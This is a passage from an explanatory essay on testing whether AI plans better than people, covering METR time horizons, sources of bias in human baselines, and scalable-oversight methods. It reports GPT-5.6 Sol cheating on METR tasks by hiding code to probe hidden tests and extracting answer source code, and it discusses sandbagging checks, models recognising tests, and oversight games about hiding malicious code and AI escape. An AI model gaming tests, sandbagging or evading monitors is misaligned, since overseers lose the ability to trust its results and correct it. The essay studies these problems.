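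Naam measures benchmark performance with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. Among models in METR's data, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five extra points. Extending this rule to newer models gives horizons of roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, and six hours, 41 times Google's.

These longer horizons are extrapolations, not results from METR's tasks. METR's own measurements of long tasks also rely heavily on estimates of how long the tasks take people. In the January version of its task set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

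Some of the gap probably arises because METR's hours measure the working time of generally skilled programmers rather than experts. Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for a tenfold difference would reduce the gap to a factor of 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google. METR's maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as its contractors, and correcting for that difference would reduce the gap at OpenAI to a factor of between 1.8 and 6.6.

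Other errors in the human times could explain much of the remainder. ErnestScribbler found a factor of 2.3 for a systematic error, which could shrink a gap of 3.3 to 1.4 or widen it to 7.6. But correcting for expert speed makes sense only if OpenAI's estimates describe someone who already knows the project. If they describe a capable newcomer, both sets of times measure the same thing, and the whole factor of 33 still needs explaining.

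Impossible requests shorten an 80% horizon much more than a 50% horizon. METR removes or rewrites tasks with confusing descriptions, but a researcher's confusing request to an agent may end up in the company's data. If 15% of requests had been impossible, Claude Opus 4.5 would have needed to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On its fitted curve for METR's original tasks, it reaches 94% only for tasks of about two and a half minutes. Its 80% horizon would therefore fall from 27 minutes to about two and a half minutes, while its 50% horizon would fall from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 2 hours 40 minutes. Naam's adjustment should correct for such requests, but a small error in the adjustment could change his result a lot.

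The choice of 80% also affects how fast agents appear to improve. We can fit METR's formula to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges:

| Horizon fitted to OpenAI's data | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than the four months Newsroom America gives for METR's chart. The 80% horizon hardly grows, but this estimate is less reliable because it is extrapolated from much longer tasks. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. These figures support his argument at 80% success but only weakly at 50%.

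People also give agents different tasks from those that benchmark designers choose. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. Someone running several agents at once can give one a task it will probably fail, which adds failures that are weak evidence of how well agents do ordinary tasks. But researchers may keep the hardest decisions for themselves, which would make the agents look better than they are.

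Benchmarks can also understate ability. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* discusses METR's study inside Anthropic, which estimated that AI progress there had roughly doubled in speed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.) She thinks the main caveat is that the study measured progress on easily graded tasks. But she also reports METR's point that AI's maths scores haven't been rising much faster than before, even though AI is helping to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

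Naam gives good reasons not to treat a nine-hour benchmark horizon as nine hours of dependable work inside a company. His factor of 33 is less convincing as an estimate of how much benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities, because differences in expertise and unclear requests could account for most of it.

### Can AI judge research?

In OpenAI's data, high-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote up to August. People still set the company's research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

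For the November report, OpenAI also asked researchers where the central ideas behind two of its models came from. According to Infobae, those who worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one of these researchers credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

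In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. Staff still thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions, though one had no confidence that this would last. These opinions are evidence of how useful the agents are, but researchers aren't impartial judges of their own ideas.

METR has tested judgment more directly. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to assess whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had ten working days of access and used five tasks. These included a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which tests conceptual reasoning using a set of rated arguments.

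Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concludes that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers" and says that external testing by METR was consistent with this. Anthropic didn't pay METR for the evaluation, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

Kinniment and colleagues included judgment tasks in METR's November update. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is closer to long-horizon planning than fixing a bug is, because the designer of a good evaluation has to anticipate shortcuts that nobody has tried and keep the evaluation difficult for future models.

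Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America doesn't define the bar, but both results can be true if a design can meet it without being useful. For example, a design might be coherent and possible to run but not worth a researcher's time. The most likely reading is that models went from failing a minimum standard to roughly meeting it within a year, but haven't yet produced an evaluation that METR would want to use.

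To compare models with people on this task, METR's staff would need to score human designs the same way, without knowing who wrote them. Most people's first ideas for an evaluation are probably not useful either. The staff would also need to score enough designs. If they had scored 20 from models and found none useful, for example, the true rate of useful designs could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

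In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An AI system could do better than people at such a test, even with human ratings as the standard. Suppose each person's rating is the argument's true quality plus random error, and any two people's ratings correlate at 0.5. An error-free judge's ratings would then correlate with each person's at √0.5, or about 0.71. A model whose ratings correlated with each person's at 0.6 would agree with people more closely than they agree with each other, which would suggest that it judges better than a typical person.

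This calculation assumes that people's errors are independent. If people share a bias, such as preferring arguments for conclusions they already believe, a model could score well by imitating it, and a model without the bias would lose marks for correct answers. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Does forecasting well mean planning well?

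Forecasting is the part of planning with the best outside check, because forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened. Researchers often score a forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average over many questions is the *Brier score*, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

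The strongest human comparison group is usually superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *ForecastBench* (Karger and colleagues, 2024) compares them with AI models on questions about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers during training. On a sample of 200 questions, the superforecasters clearly beat the best model. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, after adjusting for question difficulty (lower is better).

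The institute projected from its trend line that AI would match the human benchmark around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. That projection is based on results from models that are now old. The human benchmark was also hard to match because it combined many people's forecasts, which is usually better than relying on a typical member of the group.

Even a system that beat superforecasters might not choose well, because small errors matter most near the point where a decision changes. Suppose the firm moving to Bristol can reserve a back-up office for £10,000. Without one, it would lose £100,000 if its new lease fell through, so it should pay for the back-up if the chance of losing the lease is above 10%. If the true chance is 15%, a forecast of 8% is closer than one of 30%, and would get a better Brier score on average. But the firm would do better to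 act on the 30% forecast, which would lead it to pay £10,000 for the back-up. The 8% forecast would lead it to skip the back-up, at an expected loss of £15,000.

A forecaster also answers questions that someone else has written, so the couple could get an excellent forecast of whether the Bristol landlord will sign by 20 July and still never think of the short let. A planner also needs to know what each option would cause, which an ordinary forecast of what will happen doesn't show. For instance, firms that hire relocation managers may have harder moves than firms that don't. Someone who had learned only from past records could correctly predict more delays at those firms and wrongly conclude that hiring a relocation manager causes delays.

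Forecasts of what each option would cause are harder to test because the firm sees the result of only the option it takes. A company that makes many similar decisions can get around this by choosing at random. Suppose a courier firm could open either a central depot or one by the motorway in each of 100 towns. A person and an AI system predict the profit from both options in every town, and the firm then tosses a coin for each town to decide which to build. Later, it compares the average profit in towns where the coin matched the AI system's forecast of the more profitable option with the average in towns where it matched the person's. If the first average is clearly higher, the AI system is better at choosing depots, even if its profit forecasts were less accurate.

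## What can make a comparison with humans misleading?

Testers can choose sensible people and tasks and still get the wrong answer because the conditions favour one side. Some errors make AI look better than it is, some make people look better than they are, and others make the result less certain. Errors can also partly cancel out. For example, the people METR timed worked on unfamiliar projects, which probably lengthened the human times, but METR left out their failed attempts, which shortened those times.

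### Errors that favour AI

People may do badly on a test because they have little incentive to do well. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR gives little weight to its data on how often its testers succeeded, because they had weak incentives to finish long tasks. The essay uses the data anyway, to find the task length at which people and an AI system succeed equally often. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports that this length is about 840,000 years for Claude Opus 4.5. But if well-motivated people would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the same method gives 35.9 minutes. The essay's author replies that this assumption moves the projected date for human-level AI only from early to late 2026. Even so, a measure that can change this much with a plausible assumption about pay is of little use for describing a single model.

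People also plan worse when they lack context. A relocation manager who plans a move for an unfamiliar firm from a two-page brief will do worse than she would at her own firm. The AI system gets the same brief, so the comparison is fair in one sense, but a win shows only that the system plans better than someone new to the firm.

Errors in guessed completion times can also favour AI. METR (2026) compared its researchers' guesses with the times people later took, and found that 80% of the guesses were within a factor of four of a task's true length. Suppose twenty tasks all take eight hours, and the guesses range from 2 to 32 hours. An agent that solves most of them will appear to handle 32-hour tasks, because a few of the eight-hour tasks were guessed to take 32 hours. METR thinks correcting for this might shorten the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but it can't rule out anything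 from no change to a 60% cut.

*Contamination* means the training data contained the answers. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Excluding them changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than a tenth, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came mostly from four RE-Bench problems, on which Opus 4.5 had succeeded no more than half the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded at least 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects instead that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems. A lower score on private tasks is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove contamination.

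Keeping the tasks private doesn't fully solve the problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's tasks are public, so an AI company could train on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. If a planning test uses a real project from the past, the model may also already know how the project went. For example, a model that has read about a firm's move in 2024 may know that the new building's lift broke down, so its plan to hire extra movers would look like foresight.

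### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

An AI agent can also get a high score by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR caught this model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

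METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting the attempts as failures puts GPT-5.6 Sol slightly below Opus 4.6, while counting them as successes gives it a result of nearly seven working weeks. If it had worked honestly, it would presumably have solved some of these tasks and failed others, so its real ability on them is probably somewhere in between.

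Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated is fair only if those tasks were no harder for it than the rest. If it cheated mainly when it was stuck, the remaining attempts make it look too capable. Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

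METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Instead, it used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals in software and research. METR also believes that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so a different prompt might have produced a different horizon.

Even a few cheating attempts can change a model's measured time horizon. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, an AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts, and human reviewers confirmed that 14 (about 4% of all attempts) were cheating. Counting those 14 as failures cut the time horizon from 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

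### Errors that favour people

When METR estimates how long tasks take people, it leaves out failed attempts because its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, according to its January 2026 note on the limits of its method. Treating a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours would lengthen the recorded human times and give AI systems more credit. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) did adjust task lengths for human success rates where data were available. Which method is fairer depends on why people stopped, since a tester who gives up because the task is hard provides evidence about its length, unlike one who gives up over poor pay.

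A poorly chosen harness makes an AI system look worse than it is. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's harness but less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex harness, although METR couldn't use exactly the same tasks for both. METR suspects that the Codex harness suits a different kind of work. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

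The best harness also differs between models. When METR replaced its testing software, the estimate for o3 on the same tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Picking the best harness for each model after seeing the results would favour AI, since some of the differences are due to luck. METR avoids this by using a small set of practice tasks to choose the harness, then running the test on different tasks.

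Too small a computing budget can also make an AI system look less capable than it is. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens (short chunks of text) per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped much. If the score had still been climbing at the limit, it would have reflected METR's budget more than the model's ability.

Some tasks are impossible for the AI agent because their instructions are ambiguous or they require a tool it lacks. Removing seven such tasks raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. But METR found them by reading only failed attempts, so it would have missed tasks with flaws that made them too easy. Test designers also tend to write tasks that current models can't do, which may select problems that are unusually hard for AI.

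An AI system might also do worse on purpose when it recognises a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to recognise its tasks easily, so it looked for sandbagging in 81 records that included the model's reasoning. Its AI monitor flagged seven, but these turned out to be false alarms, and METR found no sandbagging. Even if METR's checks catch every case, finding none in 81 records is compatible with sandbagging in up to about 4% of attempts. The monitor had also caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier trial.

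A comparison could favour AI if the system recognises that it is being tested and works more carefully than it would for a customer. There is some evidence for this concern, since METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. A tester could check for this effect by giving the system similar planning problems in two forms, one as an obvious test and the other as an ordinary request from a client.

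### Small samples and saturated tests

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI researchers often compare models with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, colleagues or online workers. Graduate students would probably beat the average adult at a travel puzzle but lose to a travel agent, so comparing a model with them could understate or overstate its relative ability, depending on whether the claim is about average adults or experts. Nathan Witkin makes a similar complaint in *Transformer*, that METR tested a very small, biased sample of its peers.

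Romero and colleagues also cite a 2025 review of human baselines by Kevin Wei and co-authors, which found that researchers used samples that were small or chosen for convenience, gave people and AI models different sets of questions, and didn't report the uncertainty in their results. To correct for unrepresentative samples, Romero and colleagues use an AI model to estimate how the world's population would perform, based on details such as the sample's age and education. This could make claims about "human-level" AI more consistent, but it relies on AI to estimate the human score and wouldn't help much with a comparison against relocation managers.

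Good reporting at least lets readers see these weaknesses. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for details of the number of participants, their qualifications, how testers recruited them, what resources the participants could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why and offer another point of reference. For tests of general abilities, Burnell and colleagues add that humans and AI systems should use the same response format.

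Even careful testers have to make choices that affect the result. For example, METR combines several people's times with a geometric mean, and an ordinary average would make its human times about 25% longer.

These choices matter more as a test approaches *saturation*, when the best systems succeed so often that it no longer separates them. If an agent solves every task, a longer horizon always fits METR's formula better than a shorter one, so the test can set a minimum for the horizon but no maximum. Opus 4.6 came close to this point. When METR recalculated its 50% horizon as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's record. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and extended it toward longer tasks.

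Adding more long tasks reduces the uncertainty. When METR added some in January, the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But none of the tasks in that set took longer than 30 hours.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose blind judges compare office-move plans by an AI system and by relocation managers. If both sides are equally good, the AI system should win half of the comparisons. The tester wants to know whether its true win rate is 60%. By convention, testers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance, or *power*, of detecting one that does. The number of comparisons they need is:

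*n* = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting an AI system's advantage takes only 47 comparisons if its true win rate is 70%, but about 780 if it is 55%. With 20 comparisons, the system would have to win at least 15 to reach the 5% level, and a system with a true win rate of 60% would do that only about one time in eight.

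This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, but a system that understands one firm's move will probably do well on the same firm's other moves. If there are *m* comparisons per firm and results within a firm have a correlation of ρ, the tester needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many comparisons. With four comparisons per firm and a correlation of 0.2, the number needed rises from 194 to about 310.

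METR's roughly 230 tasks come from about 80 families of similar tasks. If the families were equal in size and results within each family had a correlation of 0.5, the full set would provide about as much information as 119 independent tasks. Running the AI system several times on each task makes the score for that task more precise but adds no new tasks.

High reliability takes even more evidence to establish. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. That number makes sense because a system that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row.

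### When the task takes weeks

Human baselines become impractical at the plan lengths where long-horizon planning matters most. If each of the 194 plans took an expert a month, or 167 hours, the experts would work for about 32,400 hours, or 16 years of one person's time. This would cost $3.9 million at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for their experts. The testers would also have to stop the experts from consulting AI for a month, and newer models might well come out before they finished.

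Testers can ask experts to estimate how long the work would take a person. With METR's typical error, the true time for a task estimated at 160 hours could be anywhere from 40 to 640 hours. Averaging four independent estimates would reduce the error from a factor of four to a factor of two, but it wouldn't remove a bias that the experts share. People in Buehler and colleagues' experiments overestimated how long others would take, and the same bias here would make the AI look more capable than it is.

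Testers can also compare AI systems with records of past human projects, as METR did with the NanoGPT speedrun. The people in these records had real incentives and knew their projects well. But the records rarely include abandoned ideas or hours spent thinking, and an AI model's training data may include accounts of the project. Testers can reduce the training data problem by starting the AI system where the project currently stands, as METR did by asking agents to improve on a recent speedrun record.

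Another substitute is to let people work with AI, which makes long tasks more affordable and can show that a task is possible when nobody has time to do it alone. If a relocation manager with an AI system plans no better than the system alone, she adds nothing, which is close to Cotra's test for supremacy. But the comparison can't show how either would do against a person working without AI, and testers would have to repeat it whenever a better model came out.

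### A protocol for a fair test

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks testers to plan their analysis in advance, run a pilot and calibrate their baselines. It also asks for checks on contamination, gaming and whether the model knows it is in a test. A test of whether an AI system plans office moves better than relocation managers could follow these rules:

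1. Decide which relocation managers the result should describe, and recruit them from many firms.
2. Pay people more for better plans.
3. Give both sides the same file on each firm, with time to study it before the test starts.
4. Score every attempt, including abandoned ones, and record why people stopped.
5. Time people on at least some of the longest problems, and publish the likely error in any guessed times.
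6. Write new problems after the AI system's training has ended, and keep them private.
7. Choose the harness on practice problems and don't change it during the test.
8. Raise the computing budget until the score levels off, and report the cost alongside the managers' wages.
9. Define cheating in advance, look for it in successful attempts, and publish results that count it both as failure and as success.
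10. Present some problems as ordinary client requests, and check whether the system behaves differently.
11. Have an expert confirm that every problem is solvable, and include some that the AI system is likely to fail.
12. Set the number of comparisons in advance, with at least 194 if a 60% win rate would matter and more if several problems come from the same firm.

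## How can people measure whether AI plans exceed what they can check?

The tests described so far mainly measure whether an AI system plans better than people. The system passes a separate threshold when people can no longer tell its good plans from its bad ones. A firm deciding what to delegate also needs to know whether the system has passed that threshold, because the firm can use plans that its staff could not have written, provided they would notice a bad one.

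A system can pass the two thresholds in either order. A satnav finds better routes through an unfamiliar city than most drivers could, but a driver can quickly check on a map that the route ends at the hotel. A mediocre AI system might give the firm a 400-page moving plan that is worse than a relocation manager's, and nobody would have time to discover that it was worse. One sign that a system has passed the second threshold is that reviewers approve flawed plans about as often as sound ones. Both thresholds depend on who the people are and how much time they get.

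### Why a plan can be easier to check than to find

When all the rules of a puzzle are known, we can calculate how much easier it is to check a plan than to find one. Suppose the puzzle's state consists of *n* yes-or-no facts, such as whether block A is on block B. To check a plan, a reviewer confirms at each step that the rules allow the action, then updates the facts it changes. This takes time proportional to the number of steps. To find a plan, a solver may have to search through 2ⁿ states, or about a billion for 30 facts.

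In 1994, the computer scientist Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists for such problems is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The result concerns the worst case, and some planning problems are easy. In Blocksworld, for example, putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up always works.

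Even the shortest plan can be too long to check step by step. The Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a reviewer who checked one move per second would need about 585 billion years for 64 discs. But a short rule describes the same plan. To move a stack, use this rule to move everything above the largest disc to the spare peg, move the largest disc, then use the rule again to move the rest on top of it. A reviewer can prove in a few lines that this works for any number of discs. How hard a plan is to check therefore depends on how the planner presents it as well as on its length.

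Confirming that a plan works doesn't show that it is the best one. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists within a given number of steps is also PSPACE-complete. People could therefore be sure that an AI system's plan would reach the goal without knowing whether a much shorter plan existed.

### What makes real plans harder to check

A Blocksworld reviewer knows what every action does, but the firm's managers don't know how staff will react to a longer commute. To check the step "announce the move in March", they have to make their own forecast, and forecasting is much of the work of planning. Uncertainty also multiplies the cases to consider. If ten events could each go either way, the year could turn out in 1,024 ways, and a plan that works in most of them may fail badly in one.

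Goals are often vague. Two managers could agree on everything that will happen under a plan and still disagree about whether it "keeps disruption low". If they replace that aim with a target, such as a limit on the number of days the office is closed, a plan could meet the target by making everyone work through two weekends.

When results arrive late, reviewers get little practice. Someone who checks delivery routes learns the same evening which objections were right. A manager might review three office moves in a career, and by the time the results of one are clear, she may have forgotten her objections.

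Length is a bigger problem here than in a puzzle, because nobody has a complete list of facts to update after each step. The reviewer has to look for conflicts between steps instead, such as an electrician needing the power on in a week when another contractor has switched it off. A plan with 300 steps has 44,850 pairs of steps, which would take about 125 hours to check at ten seconds each. In practice, a reviewer checks only the pairs that seem likely to conflict and misses any conflicts among the rest.

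The overseer can also be wrong. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the question of what an overseer should do when a system seems to be misbehaving on a task that people struggle to evaluate. An overseer who overrules every step they dislike loses the benefit of a planner that is better than they are.

### Sandwiching

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are at a task. To test such a method, researchers need a way to tell whether the supervision succeeded. Ajeya Cotra's 2021 *sandwiching* proposal provides one by using a task where the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or anything experts have written, and then experts judge the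 result.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simple version of such a test with ten people. Five answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions on specialised subjects. The other five answered 100 questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, though such a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants could question an AI model that had broad knowledge but often made mistakes. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

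Both tests came with correct answers, so the researchers didn't need experts. They also left out the best participant in each group, whose high unaided score suggested that they were too skilled to count as a non-expert. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% alone, while the other four averaged 57%. Including the two top scorers would have raised the unaided averages to about 62% on the exam and from 49% to 57% on the stories, so the benefit for a more mixed group was probably smaller. The design is still useful, although the model is long out of date.

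The firm's office staff could question an AI system about its moving plans and decide which to approve, and relocation managers could then score the approved plans. This works only until the AI system plans better than the relocation managers, because after that nobody can serve as the expert. Time limits partly solve this problem, since ordinary readers in the story task became non-experts just because they were hurried. Testers could give some relocation managers an hour with each plan and others a week, and treat the slower group's verdicts as the reference. If the two groups often disagreed, an hour would be too short, but if they agreed, either an hour might be enough or both groups might be missing the same thing.

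### How much of the gap can a weak supervisor close?

Researchers can also use a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor, which makes experiments faster and cheaper. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this in three steps. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) compares the three results:

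PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the models predict which of two moving plans will finish sooner. The small model is right 60% of the time. The large one is right 72% of the time after learning from the small model's labels and 80% after learning from real outcomes. The PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6, so weak supervision achieved 60% of the possible improvement.

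The larger model can do better than its supervisor because it may already be able to do the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to encourage confident predictions. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and no method worked in every setting. The third kind of task, chess puzzles, was the closest to planning.

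PGR is unstable when the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is small. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a method that raised one model's accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to 81.5%, while its PGR rose from 7% to 120.5%. These figures imply the supervisor and the ceiling were less than six points apart. A PGR above 100% means the model did better with flawed labels than with correct ones. The measure stops being meaningful if the supervisor beats the ceiling, as happened in one test in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), where the supervisor scored 89.4% and the ceiling was 89.1%.

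*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the two models were closer in size, which isn't encouraging for people supervising a far better planner. Burns and colleagues also warn that their experiments may make the problem look too easy. GPT-4's training data included human writing with examples of good performance on these tasks, but a system that plans better than any person would have no such examples. It might also learn to imitate its human supervisors' mistakes, since its training would have covered those far better than GPT-4's covered a small model's mistakes.

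A high PGR also doesn't mean the supervisor can check the larger model's plans. In the moving example, the small model's predictions are still right only 60% of the time after the larger model has overtaken it. The firm would have a better planner but no better way to tell when that planner was wrong. Because the formula includes the ceiling, nobody can calculate a PGR for ten-year plans until the outcomes of enough such plans are known.

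### Debate

In *debate*, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. If one model defends the moving plan, the other has a reason to look for the plan's worst step, and the managers can concentrate on that step instead of checking all 300.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They showed that, in theory, a judge with limited time could use it to settle any question in PSPACE, including whether a plan exists, if both debaters argued perfectly. Suppose one debater claims to have a correct solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 64 discs. The opponent asks for the position halfway through, then chooses the half that it thinks contains a mistake. The debaters repeat this with the chosen half, and after at most 64 rounds a single move is left, which the judge can check quickly.

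A debate about the office move could narrow in the same way, but it might end with the claim that most staff will accept a longer commute. The managers would know exactly what the disagreement was about and still have no way to settle it. Debate helps much more with checking a long plan than with predicting its unknown consequences.

Experiments have mostly used questions with known answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked judges about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote the story, so a judge could confirm that some of their evidence was real. A judge can't check a plan's forecasts this way, such as its estimate of next year's staff turnover, because the events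 haven't happened yet.

Bowman and colleagues also describe *market making*, a variant in which one model tries at each turn to change the judge's belief as much as possible. It is meant partly to avoid encouraging unnecessary long-horizon planning in the arguing models.

### Oversight as the gap in ability grows

A test with one supervisor and one AI system can't show how quickly oversight fails as systems improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by having many language models play against each other in four games. In each game, an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. Every model gets one rating as an overseer, *S*, and another as an opponent, *O*, on the Elo scale used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is:

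*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*O* − *S*)/400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an equally rated opponent and a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. In their theory, skill at a game stays flat for models too weak to play it, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and becomes flat again once models play perfectly.

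The slopes of the two lines determine what happens as AI improves. In the debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained no advantage. In Backdoor Code, where the opponent hides a malicious function in a program, opponents gained more from general ability than overseers did. The stronger opponents' hidden functions were more likely to work but no harder to spot.

The table shows the results of the earlier experiments and the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the opponent's general ability is 400 points above the overseer's.

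| Test | What the overseer had to do | Result | Were there plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Answer exam and reading questions with an AI model's help | About 10 points above the model alone | No |
| Burns and colleagues | Label language tasks, chess puzzles and chatbot answers | Half to nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks | Only in chess puzzles |
| Khan and colleagues | Judge debates about stories | 88% correct for people | No |
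| Debate (Engels and colleagues) | Judge debates on general questions | 51.7% | No |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% | Tactics, but no written plan |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious code | 10.0% | No |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% | Yes, five actions at a time |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time in Debate, so the 51.7% result there is close to no oversight at all, even though it is far higher than the results for the other three games. Random play almost never wins those three.

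Wargames is the only one of these tests built around explicit plans in an open-ended setting. Over five simulated months, the opponent and the overseer each submit five actions a month, and a third AI model decides what happens. The overseer receives only its own side's account of events and never sees the opponent's list of actions, so the game doesn't test whether anyone can review a plan. The third model may also have influenced the results, because it kept inventing similar events. The same fictional scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, appeared in 12% of the transcripts.

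These estimates already assume the best use of *nested oversight*, in which each system helps to supervise a slightly more capable one, and the chain fails if any link fails. Nesting helps only where overseers already have an advantage. Suppose equally capable models have equal ratings in an oversight game, and ratings rise point for point with general ability. One step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Two 200-point steps each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed only about 6% of the time. But if the rules give overseers a 400-point advantage over equally capable opponents, crossing the same 400-point gap succeeds 50% of the time in one step and 58% in two.

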